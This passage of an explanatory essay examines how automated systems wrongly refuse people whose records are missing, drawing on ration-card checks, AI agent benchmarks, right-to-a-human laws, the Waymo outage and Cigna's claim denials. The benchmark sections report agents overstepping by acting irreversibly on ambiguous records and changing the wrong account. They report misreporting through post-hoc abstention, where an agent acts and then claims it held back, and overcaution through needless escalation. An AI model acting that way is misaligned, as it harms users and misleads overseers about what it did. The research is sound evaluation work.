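Reports from the centres suggest that failed checks are common. In a Pulitzer Center survey that Tyagi cites, three-quarters of anganwadi workers reported frequent network failures during facial recognition. Each attempt took over three minutes, and the checks added more than three hours to a day's work. Della Lena and Crispino interviewed seven staff in a remote district of Andhra Pradesh for *In Andhra’s tribal Anganwadis, digital apps are adding to workers’ burdens*. The staff described poor or absent connectivity, too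 few phones and faults in the apps. These interviews suggest that the state which handled Smartcards well has the problem too, though they can't show how often food goes undelivered.

Facial recognition can also serve as a fallback, for example when labourers' fingerprints have worn away. In July 2025 Himachal Pradesh became the first state to offer it at ration shops statewide, partly to help older and disabled people. But it needs the same internet connection and central servers as the fingerprint scan, so it doesn't work when those are down.

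### Looking for refusals that nobody reports

If false refusals appear in neither complaints nor logs, an operator has to look for them. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend call centres that ring thousands of beneficiaries a day and ask what they received. When they tried phone monitoring in the state of Telangana, the quality of service improved significantly.

A hotel chain could estimate its wrongful refusals by checking a small random sample. Suppose its agents refuse 1,000 unregistered guests in a year and five complain. The chain picks 100 of the 1,000 at random, checks their claims with the booking websites, and finds that 20 had paid for a room. Its best estimate is then 200 wrongful refusals, with a plausible range of roughly 130 to 290. Counting complaints would have found five at most. The check takes little effort if software does it, but it works only if the agent recorded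 each guest's details before turning them away.

Any such check will miss some people. A phone survey can't reach a widow without a phone, and an agency has no reference number for a booking it lost. For ration cards, Muralidharan and colleagues therefore want the government to bear a heavy burden of proof before deleting one. They suggest doing so only after a linked card has gone unused for 12 months in a row and someone has visited the address. The visit is essential because a family that the machine has turned away every month for a year has the same record of non-use as a family that doesn't exist.

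## Can AI agents tell when their records do not settle a case?

Many wrongful refusals are never discovered, so it would help if the agent itself noticed when its records don't settle a case. It can fail to notice because the lookup result doesn't show that anything is missing, and then even a careful agent will go wrong. It can also see that something is missing and carry on regardless. An operator needs to know which is happening, because a better model can't make up for a lookup that leaves out this information. Several experiments published in 2026 help to distinguish the two problems.

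### What an agent should know before it acts

Yue Zhao and colleagues propose a standard in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. They start from an idea in linguistics, that a request takes certain things for granted. Someone who asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that there is exactly one. Under the standard, the agent may cancel it only if every such assumption meets one of three conditions:

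- What the agent has seen shows that the assumption is true. For example, a search that lists every match lists only one.
- The agent has asked the user about it, and the user has answered or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- The agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

Unlike the thresholds worked out earlier, this standard requires the agent to look or ask however small the chance of a mistake. For the woman with the email, the assumption is that the hotel owes her a room, and an empty search doesn't show that it does. Asking her doesn't help much either, because her word is in doubt, so the agent would have to ask the agency or a manager. Telling her about the doubt while the hotel can still reverse its decision is close to provisional service.

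Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every agent, however capable. If the user gives the same instruction in two situations, and every lookup the agent is allowed to make returns the same results in both, the agent has the same information at each step until it asks someone. It must therefore be equally likely to act before asking anyone in both situations. A safeguard such as an extra line in its instructions may make it act less often, but by the same amount in each.

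The main example compares one matching record with two, but the proof also applies to the hotel. If a genuine guest and a forger bring identical emails and the search comes back empty for both, no agent can admit the genuine guest more often than the forger without asking someone. A second source helps only to the extent that its answers differ between genuine guests and forgers. Suppose the agent can also query the booking website, which confirms 60 per cent of genuine guests and no forgers. The agent's admission rates for the two groups can then differ by at most 60 percentage points. It reaches that limit by admitting everyone the website confirms and nobody else. If it guesses about the others, it admits forgers at the same rate as the remaining genuine guests.

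### A second record listed, counted or hidden

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 instructions like the one about Sophia Silva to test what agents do. Each agent had tools to search, open a record and take an action it could not undo. The researchers varied what the search returned when two records fitted the name equally well. The agent should ask before acting, since nothing in the instruction identifies which record the user means. They tested 36 models from many vendors, which they call earlier agents, and three of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent acted.

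| What the search shows | Earlier agents (average) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record, and only one exists | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| One record, with a second one hidden | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| One record, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| One record, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the search hid the second record, every model acted about as often as when there was only one record. This result reflects the tool more than the agent, because the tool's description gave no reason to expect a hidden record.

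The count is a fairer test of the models because it showed that a second reservation existed, and one more search would have found it. Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked, but 23 of the 36 still acted in more than half of their runs. They opened the second record in only about 30 per cent of runs. After opening it, they acted 8 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they had not looked. Some of that difference may arise because cautious agents are more inclined to look. But when the researchers let one model, gpt-oss-120b, reason for longer, it opened the second record in 95 per cent of runs instead of 8, and acted on an ambiguous request in 3 per cent instead of 95. It still acted almost every time when only one record existed.

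The newest models always opened the second record after seeing a count, and then asked. They were also far more cautious when the search carried a note that other records might match, but they did not distinguish between cases. Even when there was just one record, they acted in only 4, 13 and 6 per cent of runs with the note. If a hotel's search always warns that bookings may be missing, its agent could likewise query nearly every guest.

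Instructions have a similar weakness. Adding a line that told the earlier agents to ask in doubtful cases cut their rate of acting under the count from 54 to 9 per cent. But 16 of the 36 agents then acted in at most a quarter of the runs where a single record fitted and they had no reason to ask. Only seven used the line selectively. The line also told agents to ask if no record fitted the description, but the experiments only tested whether agents notice one record too many. None included a case like the hotel's, where a record is missing.

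The researchers also tried 13 of the earlier agents with an action that could be undone. Agents that had held back now acted more often. But of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 mentioned the other record in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A hotel that offers provisional rooms should therefore have its booking software send the terms to the guest, because an agent may hand over the key without explaining that the room is only for one night.

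### When the user vouches for the record

Users sometimes make claims that the records contradict. In another set of tests by Zhao and colleagues, a user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, although the folder's record showed one item. Twenty-seven earlier agents reliably deleted the folder when it really was empty. When the user falsely said it was empty, these agents deleted it in 28 per cent of runs, compared with 67 per cent when the user said nothing about the contents. The false claim made them more careful, seemingly because it gave them something to check.

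A false claim about a second record had the opposite effect. When the user said Sophia Silva had only one reservation, but the search counted two, 18 earlier agents acted in 78 per cent of runs on average, up from 65 per cent without the claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents check a claim against the record they are about to act on, but believe what the user says about other records unless the search displays them. Older models might therefore also be too quick to believe a guest who says she has a booking that the agent can't see, though these tests can't confirm it. The newest models never acted on a false claim of either kind.

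*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests a situation closer to the guest's. The researchers withheld a record the agent needed, and in one version the requester said that someone had already checked it and found it satisfactory. They concluded that agents respond more to a requester's conflicting claim than to missing evidence alone. This is worrying because an impostor can easily make such a claim.

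### Two customers with the same name

Hidden records can cause serious harm in an ordinary customer-service task. Zhao and colleagues used the retail part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Its lookup takes a name and zip code and returns the first matching customer. This never causes trouble in the original data because no two customers share both. The researchers added a second customer with the requester's name and zip code to 87 tasks and ran 13 earlier agents on them, with another model playing the requester.

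When the lookup returned the other customer first, agents changed that person's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations. The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol, did little better, changing the wrong account 18 times in 80 conversations. Both had always opened a second record when a search showed there was one, but this lookup did not show it.

The researchers then compared other lookups, this time with a simulated customer who could give a street address if asked. The results are percentages of the 13 earlier agents' conversations.

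| What the lookup returns | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other customer | 26 | 92 | 12 |
| Both customers | 4 | 30 | 55 |
| Both customers, with streets partly masked | 1 | 8 | 65 |
| Nothing until the street matches | 0 | 0 | 67 |

When only one customer had that name, the agents completed 66 per cent of tasks. Returning both customers prevented most of the wrong changes, but agents then opened both profiles to tell them apart and often repeated the wrong person's details. With the streets masked, agents disclosed details in their questions instead. In nearly two-thirds of the conversations where this could happen, the agent named the other customer's street, typically by asking which of the two addresses was right.

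The *street check* in the last row avoids both problems. When two customers match, the lookup returns a message that a street is needed, and it returns an account only if the street fits one of them. The two zeros result from this design, not from the agents' good judgement. The more informative result is that the check barely reduced the number of completed tasks, though all the simulated customers knew their street and told the truth. The check can tell two records apart, but it can't prove who is asking. An impostor who knows the address would pass, as an attacker with an employee's details might at a service desk.

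### Acting first and abstaining afterwards

A good lookup is useful only if the agent responds to what it finds. *AgentAbstain*, by Xun Liu and colleagues, measures this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair, but in the other, a single change to the instruction, a tool or the stored data gives it a reason to stop. In one pair, the agent is asked to write a briefing based on a draft law, after checking that the approved version is from 2024. In the task where it should stop, the file is marked 2024 but the official registry lists the year as 2025.

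An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in one task and abstains in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random would score at most 25 per cent. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4. The average was 45.7 per cent. On average, the models passed 81 per cent of the tasks where they should act but only 59 per cent of those where they should abstain.

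Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem in the test. Pairs of this kind had an average score of 28 per cent and a best score of 40, whereas pairs with a broken tool averaged about 56. The woman at the desk presents an agent with this hardest kind of problem, because her email conflicts with an empty search. Many of the failures were clearly due to the models themselves. When a problem emerged only while the agent was working, 74 per cent of the failures to stop happened after a tool had already shown what was wrong.

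In the worst failures, which Liu and colleagues call *post-hoc abstention*, the agent takes the action and afterwards claims to have held back. Seven models, asked to cancel a flight and rebook, cancelled it before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the traveller without a flight. A hotel agent would make the same mistake if it cancelled a booking under the husband's name to replace it with one under the wife's, and then found that it wasn't allowed to create bookings. Post-hoc abstention occurred in only 115 of the runs where agents should have stopped, or 2.6 per cent. But on tasks that involved changing something, the rate was about 10 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9 per cent for GPT-5.2. An operator can prevent some of these cases in software, for example by blocking a cancellation until a replacement is confirmed.

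In another 18 per cent of runs, the agent held back but never clearly said so. This doesn't damage the records, but it could leave a guest waiting in the lobby for an answer that isn't coming.

The models were also no more likely to hold back when an action would change stored data than when they only had to report something. Operators therefore have good reason to decide in advance which actions an agent may take provisionally, as Povey's test requires, rather than leave the agent to judge each time whether it could undo the step.

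The test has two limits as a guide to unregistered cases. It counts both refusals and requests for clarification as abstention, so an agent that flatly sent the woman away could get the same credit as one that asked for help. Its newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also have successors now, though these may not be better at stopping. In the test, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, by 13 and 22 points, but newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at completing tasks and worse at stopping.

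### Asking for what is missing

An agent that stops must also ask for the right information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) test this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by making facts missing, ambiguous or contradictory. In one task, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a motor race without a definition of "quick". The agent can question a simulated human, which supplies a fact only if the question is about one of the gaps.

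Their score, called Ask-F1, balances two quantities. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap. Recall, *R*, is the share of the gaps that it asks about. The score is

2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

If an agent finds four of five gaps with five questions, its precision and recall are both 0.8, and so is their combined score. If it needs 50 questions to find the same four, precision falls to 0.08 and the score to about 0.15, so asking about everything is a poor strategy.

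The next table compares how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts, first with all the facts supplied and then when it had to ask for them. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Database tasks, facts supplied | Database tasks, had to ask | Ask-F1 | Programming tasks, facts supplied | Programming tasks, had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |
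| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |

The fall is large partly because the agent must resolve every gap to succeed. An agent that caught each gap 80 per cent of the time would catch all four in a typical task only about 41 per cent of the time, and these models fell well short of that. The two GPT models asked only one or two questions per task and filled the remaining gaps with confident assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked more, but sometimes submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong.

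Agents also had to start work before they could see what was missing. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, it found 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it also had access to the database. An agent told to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss many gaps. Similarly, the hotel's agent has no reason to ask about the agency until its own search fails.

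Training can make a model better at asking for help. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, by scoring its questions. It gained 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also received a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks of one kind, it asked better questions and succeeded more often on 30 new ones. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a general skill.

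That conclusion may be too strong, since both kinds of task came from the same benchmark and every task contained at least three gaps. The model was never given a task in which it should have asked no questions, so the training can't show that it would avoid questioning a manager when the records settle the matter. The rewards also include only a small penalty for taking up the human's time. In a task with four gaps, a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of finding a new one. An operator whose manager covers many desks would want a larger penalty.

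Newer models score higher. In Scale Labs' current rankings for this benchmark, Muse Wonder 1.0 is first with 79.7, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. These may not be success rates, so they don't show exactly how much models have improved. But across both kinds of task combined, no model in the paper scored above 62 on precision, recall, Ask-F1 or success when it had to ask.

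A perfect score on these tasks would still leave part of the hotel's problem unsolved, because the missing fact concerns what the user wants, and the simulated human always knows it. The hotel's duty manager may know no more than the AI agent about a booking that the agency never sent.

### Committees that escalate too much

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and ask too readily. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) treats escalation as a separate answer from refusal, so its test is closer to the choice at the front desk. It uses accident investigations and emergency-management records to build 600 scenarios in which a supervisor or colleague makes a request. The agent must comply, refuse or escalate, and each answer is right in a third of the scenarios.

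The researchers tested eight models in three arrangements. In the simplest, one agent decided alone. In the second, a specialist considered whether the request broke policy, might cause hidden harm or needed oversight, then advised the deciding agent. In the third, three specialists each considered one of these questions, discussed any disagreement and passed their views to the deciding agent.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Average over-escalation |
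|---|---|---|
| One agent | 59.13 per cent | 3.79 per cent |
| One specialist advising a final agent | 59.93 per cent | 15.75 per cent |
| Three specialists advising a final agent | 55.48 per cent | 28.27 per cent |

Over-escalation here means the percentage of cases calling for compliance or refusal that the system escalated. The committee escalated more than a quarter of these cases and was less accurate overall. One reason is that some final agents gave great weight to a single specialist's recommendation to escalate. Mistral Small followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8 per cent of the time, but a lone recommendation to comply only 0.2 per cent of the time. For most models, a simple majority vote among the specialists led to less over-escalation than letting the final agent weigh their advice.

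The low over-escalation figure for single agents does not necessarily mean that they judged cases well. Two of the smallest models never over-escalated, but they were right in only 41 and 44 per cent of cases, and giving the same answer every time would score about 33 per cent. They probably hardly ever escalated, even when a case needed it.

Sheshanarayana and Magar also rewrote each request in three ways, adding urgency, an appeal to authority or a suggestion that everyone else had agreed. Single agents gave the same answer to the original and all three rewrites in 84 per cent of scenarios on average, and committees did so in 73 per cent. A hotel that adds a fraud specialist and a policy specialist to its agent could therefore have a system that calls the manager more often and is more easily swayed by pressure.

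The models were already old when the study appeared in November 2026. Six were open models from 2024 or 2025 and the other two were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers ran each combination only once. All three specialists were looking for reasons not to comply, and adding one to argue for the guest might have changed the result. Above all, the agents read a complete account of the situation and had no records to search, so the test can't show whether they would notice a gap in records.

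Single agents can escalate needlessly too. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes an agent that correctly told a customer that a completed exchange could not be changed. When the customer objected, the agent transferred them to a human instead of repeating the policy. The records had already settled the case, and nothing had changed except that the customer was annoyed.

### The closest tests to a missing entry

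None of these four studies tests whether an agent refuses, guesses, escalates or serves provisionally when a legitimate person or item is missing from a registry. A brief search for newer work found some recent benchmarks that come close but no such test, though it may have missed one.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests models on the distinction between the closed-world and open-world assumptions. A model reads evidence that doesn't mention a fact and must decide whether the answer is a certified "no" or unknown. "No" is right only if the evidence is complete for the exact question, including the person and period it covers. The model only answers questions in this test, so nobody is turned away if it gets one wrong.

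*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) is closer to the front desk case because the agent has to act. Its tasks come in pairs, with an operation that is permitted in one task but not in the other. The ordinary tools leave out the facts that the agent needs to tell the two apart, and searching again doesn't help. In some versions, the agent can get those facts by choosing to use another tool. The paired tasks resemble an honest guest and a forger who look the same until someone calls the agency, but the benchmark withholds facts about an operation rather than a person's whole entry.

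The way researchers build tests may help explain the gap. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a method that generates tasks automatically and uses a checker to remove faulty ones. The checker rejects a task if the expected action involves an entity missing from the database, because no agent could complete it. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it would also reject a task in which a hotel should honour a booking that never reached its system.

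A suitable test could combine the pairs from AgentAbstain with the extra tool from EpiSEM-Bench. Each pair would contain a genuine guest and an impostor with the same email and the same empty search result. The agency's records would distinguish them in some pairs, and only a manager could decide in others. The score would need to count false refusals, false acceptances and unnecessary calls separately, because an agent can reduce any one of them by making more of the others.

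### Which failures a better lookup would fix

One way to find the source of a failure is to show the agent the missing evidence and see whether the mistake goes away. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol never changed the wrong customer's account once the lookup listed both customers, so their 18 mistakes came from the lookup. The failure is in the model when an agent reads that two records conflict and carries on, or when it invents a missing fact it could have asked for. The extra escalation in DiscernBench came from the way the researchers combined the models.

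On this evidence, the models' failures are shrinking but not gone. The newest models respond to a count or a warning that most earlier agents ignored, although nobody has published their results on AgentAbstain's harder conflicts. Lookups remain a problem. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the source code of 418 lookup tools. Outside the benchmarks, 85 of the tools that limit how many results they return, about two in five, did not indicate when there were more. In 73 of those 85, the underlying service provided that information but the tool discarded it. Most of these tools return at least ten results, so they would rarely hide one of two Sophia Silvas, but they could easily hide names at the end of a long arrivals list.

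*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a design in which each lookup returns one of four labels: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. If a fact that the decision requires is not resolved, the agent may only abstain or escalate, and it must name what is missing. The system's designer decides in advance whether an empty match counts as a real "no", depending on how complete the source is. The hotel could treat an empty match as a "no" for direct bookings and as unknown for agency bookings, so the agent would not have to judge for itself how far to trust the list.

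These labels would help when a connection fails or the agent has an old copy of the bookings, because the agent would know to try again or check a newer source. But they would not help it decide whom to believe when the agency never sent the booking. The search would find no match for either an honest guest or a forger, and Zhao and colleagues' proof shows that no model could then tell them apart if their emails were identical. The agent needs a source outside the hotel's own system, and if it can't get an answer from the agency's computers at midnight, it has to ask a person.

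## Is there a human with the time and power to decide?

When the booking agency's computers don't respond at midnight, the agent has to ask a person. That helps the guest only if someone answers and has the power to change the result. Customer service offers the most evidence on whether this happens, because many companies already use software to deal with customers first and staff to handle whatever it can't.

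### Getting through to someone

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, cut its customer service staff because it expected digital services to reduce calls, but calls did not fall as far as it had hoped. In *HMRC customer service* (2024), the National Audit Office, which audits the British government, found that the average wait for an adviser rose from about 5 minutes in 2018–19 to almost 23 minutes in the first eleven months of 2023–24. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in January 2025 that HMRC had answered 66.4 per cent of attempts to reach an adviser in 2023–24, against a target of 85 per cent. HMRC had also cut off nearly 44,000 callers who had waited 70 minutes.

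Those callers at least got into a queue. In *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that 37 per cent of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It described customers stuck in "doom loops", where the bot kept repeating itself, often because it couldn't handle their problem. People with unregistered cases are especially likely to have such problems. The report relied partly on complaints, so it doesn't show how common the loops were, and many of the bots were simpler than today's.

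Newer bots can fail in the same way. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes how hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account of $125. A generative AI assistant told her that it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a human. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer word for word. This happened four times. The assistant had recognised that it couldn't settle her case, a step that many agents get wrong, but no human ever joined the conversation.

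Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further than most in replacing staff with software and then partly reversed course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. It estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But in November 2025 it still wanted software to do most of the work, and it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. These figures are all Klarna's own, and it had reason to look efficient to investors.

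None of these numbers measures how often customers got what they needed. Companies commonly judge a bot by *containment*, the share of conversations that never reach an employee. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, objects that this counts a customer who gives up as a success. If 100 people contact a bot and 70 never reach an employee, containment is 70 per cent whether the bot solved all 70 problems or solved 30 and the other 40 people gave up.

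Chatbots' success depends heavily on the type of problem. In a 2023 survey of 497 customers by Gartner, a technology advisory firm, chatbots resolved 58 per cent of returns and cancellations but only 17 per cent of billing disputes. The survey is small and old, and newer bots probably do better at both. But disputes would still be hard with a better language model, because the customer thinks the company's record is wrong and somebody has to decide whether to believe her.

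A transfer can also lose information about the case. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at the end of every shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014) studied nine hospitals that taught junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard format. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. The researchers compared the same hospitals before and after, so something else may have contributed. Still, if better handovers account for even half of that drop, the old ones were leaving out a lot. A duty manager who learns only that a guest has no reservation lacks the background to the case, like a doctor who hasn't been given the patient's history.

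### Taking no from a machine

Some customers will ask for a person even when the agent is right. *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025), by the consultancy Bain, describes a customer who wants a bank to reverse a fee. If an employee and then a supervisor decline, the customer may shout a bit but eventually moves on. Bain argues that most people won't accept the same answer from a bot and feel they have to take it to a human, "if only to have someone to argue with".

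Bain offers no experiment to support this. It does report that customers of US banks and telecoms companies give simple digital tasks average scores of 40 to 50, and complex ones scores close to zero or below. The gap could just mean that companies solve fewer of the complex problems. The scores also come from a survey product that Bain sells.

Experiments suggest that people care less about whether a person or an algorithm made a decision when it goes against them than when it goes their way. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) told people that an application, such as one for a loan, had succeeded or failed, and that either a person or an algorithm had decided. People whose application succeeded thought less of the company if an algorithm had made the decision. Who decided mattered much less to people whose application failed.

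Both could be true. The participants in these experiments were reacting to a final answer, but a bank's customer can usually try again, and asking for a human makes sense if only a human can change the outcome. A guest turned away by software might think no worse of the hotel and still insist on speaking to the manager, and an impostor might insist too. If most people who are refused ask for the manager, the agent no longer decides how many cases reach the manager, and many of them will be cases the records had already settled.

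Bain expects customers to accept a bot's refusal more readily once they learn that a human won't give them a better answer. A company can bring that about by making its bot more accurate or, more cheaply, by giving its staff no power to overrule it.

### California's 15-minute rule

From 1 January 2027, large companies will have to let Californian customers ask for a human. The governor signed the law in September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the United States and protects customers whose account address is in California. It exempts credit-reporting agencies, services with a free version, and most communications by hospitals.

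During its regular business hours, a covered company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every channel where it offers customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later hold below 15 minutes and the total wait below an hour.

The law defines the person the customer reaches as an employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service or technical help. It doesn't require this person to have the power to issue a refund, correct a record or make an exception.

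The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who wrote the bill, promised customers a human "who can understand their situation and help solve the problem". In June, while the bill was before the legislature, a business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked lawmakers to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the deadline or only one who could resolve the issue. The final definition doesn't mention the ability to resolve the issue, so any live representative appears to be enough.

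Zbur had more success on the length of the wait. He began with five minutes, and according to GovTech, lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour. The two sides settled on 15 minutes. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* reasonably objected to the five-minute version, arguing that demand routinely rises and falls, so a rigid limit would force companies to employ more staff. The option of an appointment answers much of this objection, but the wait can then last until the next business day.

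Enforcement looks weak. Only public prosecutors, not customers, can sue under the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. A company meets the good-faith standard if it follows commercially reasonable practices designed to achieve compliance. The Reason Foundation also noted that the earlier draft did not require companies to log their response times, which would make it hard for prosecutors to prove repeated failures. The final law doesn't require logs either.

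This would do little for the woman with the email, even if she lives in California and the hotel belongs to a chain large enough for the law to cover. At 11.40 p.m. the chain's customer service line may be closed. If it is open, the chain can offer her a call the next afternoon from someone who may have no power to change anything.

### New York City's proposal

New York City proposed a broader rule on 20 October 2026. It would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based, if technology does all or substantially all of the communicating in its customer service system, including through phone menus (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November and had not set an effective date.

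Under the right to a human that Brinsa describes, the city would presume that a business with no way to reach a person was breaking the rule, unless the business showed otherwise. Customers would normally be able to join the queue for a human in one step, such as pressing 0, and would be told roughly how long the wait was. When no staff were free or the queue was unreasonably long, the business could choose from seven alternatives, including an email address, a contact form, a callback with a stated timeframe, and the hours when staff are on duty. A hotel could therefore comply at midnight by telling the guest when the office opens.

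The proposal is stricter than California's law in other respects. It would treat it as a deceptive practice to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem, or give them irrelevant or wrong answers. Pollick's loop looks like an example.

According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a summary of Brinsa's article, businesses would also have to count the interactions that the system resolved without a transfer, and those involving customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. Some of the 40 people who gave up in the containment example would try again the next day, so the second count would include them. The logs also record whether a customer reached a person or only joined a queue, but not whether the person then corrected the charge or returned the promised call.

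The city's consumer agency may enforce its rules more vigorously than California's prosecutors. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, cites the agency's larger budget and staff. The City Council is considering a separate bill, introduced on 19 November with 14 sponsors, that would require large private businesses to let customers connect to a human.

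California's law doesn't require that the human be able to grant an exception, and neither does New York's proposal, as far as Brinsa's account shows. Colorado requires this for a narrower set of decisions. From January 2027, Elliott writes, people there can request meaningful human review when an algorithm makes a consequential decision against them, and "meaningful" means that a trained person can overturn the decision.

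| | California | New York City (proposed) | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue | Any business in the city with an automated service system | Those who use automated systems for consequential decisions, such as on credit or housing |
| What the person gets | A human within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | One step into a queue, or an alternative such as a callback | A review after a decision goes against them |
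| Must the human be able to change the result? | No | Apparently not | Yes |

Colorado's law probably doesn't cover a hotel room for the night, because the decision isn't consequential enough. Industry has also resisted the timetable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules appear, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. This resistance isn't surprising, because a reviewer with training and authority costs more than someone who answers the phone.

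### When every car asks at once

California's law waives its requirements in emergencies, including grid emergencies and computer outages, which are also times when many people need help at once. San Francisco had such an emergency on Saturday 20 December 2025, although the requests for help came from cars rather than people.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. When a traffic light loses power, its cars can treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may first request confirmation from a person that its choice is safe. Waymo adopted these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), a team of human "fleet response" agents responds to the cars' requests.

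The power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of what followed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation arrived in a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

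Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car at one dark junction, and on an ordinary day it takes little staff time. But these requests had a common cause. The earlier queue calculation was based on cases arriving independently and a reviewer who can keep up on average. If requests arrive faster than staff can handle them, the wait grows for as long as the surge lasts. If a team can answer 120 requests an hour and receives 200, then after three hours 240 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait two hours. Waymo has not said how many requests it received or how long the delays were, so the real backlog may have been much smaller.

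According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some waiting robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Staff might then have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in the Insurance Journal article that it showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits to robotaxi services, said at the time that it was looking into the incident.

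Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests its cars sent to staff. It began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures, but didn't mention adding staff to answer requests in its account. Reducing requests seems right for a situation that the cars could already handle. It would be wrong for guests whose bookings never arrived, because an agent that is told a website's connection is down still has no record of which of the website's customers have paid.

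### Reviewers who agree by habit

Staff can also keep up with a queue by approving whatever the software proposes. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported an example for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system that flagged claims where the treatment wasn't on its list of those accepted for the diagnosis. Its doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the article and said that the system helped it pay for routine care faster.

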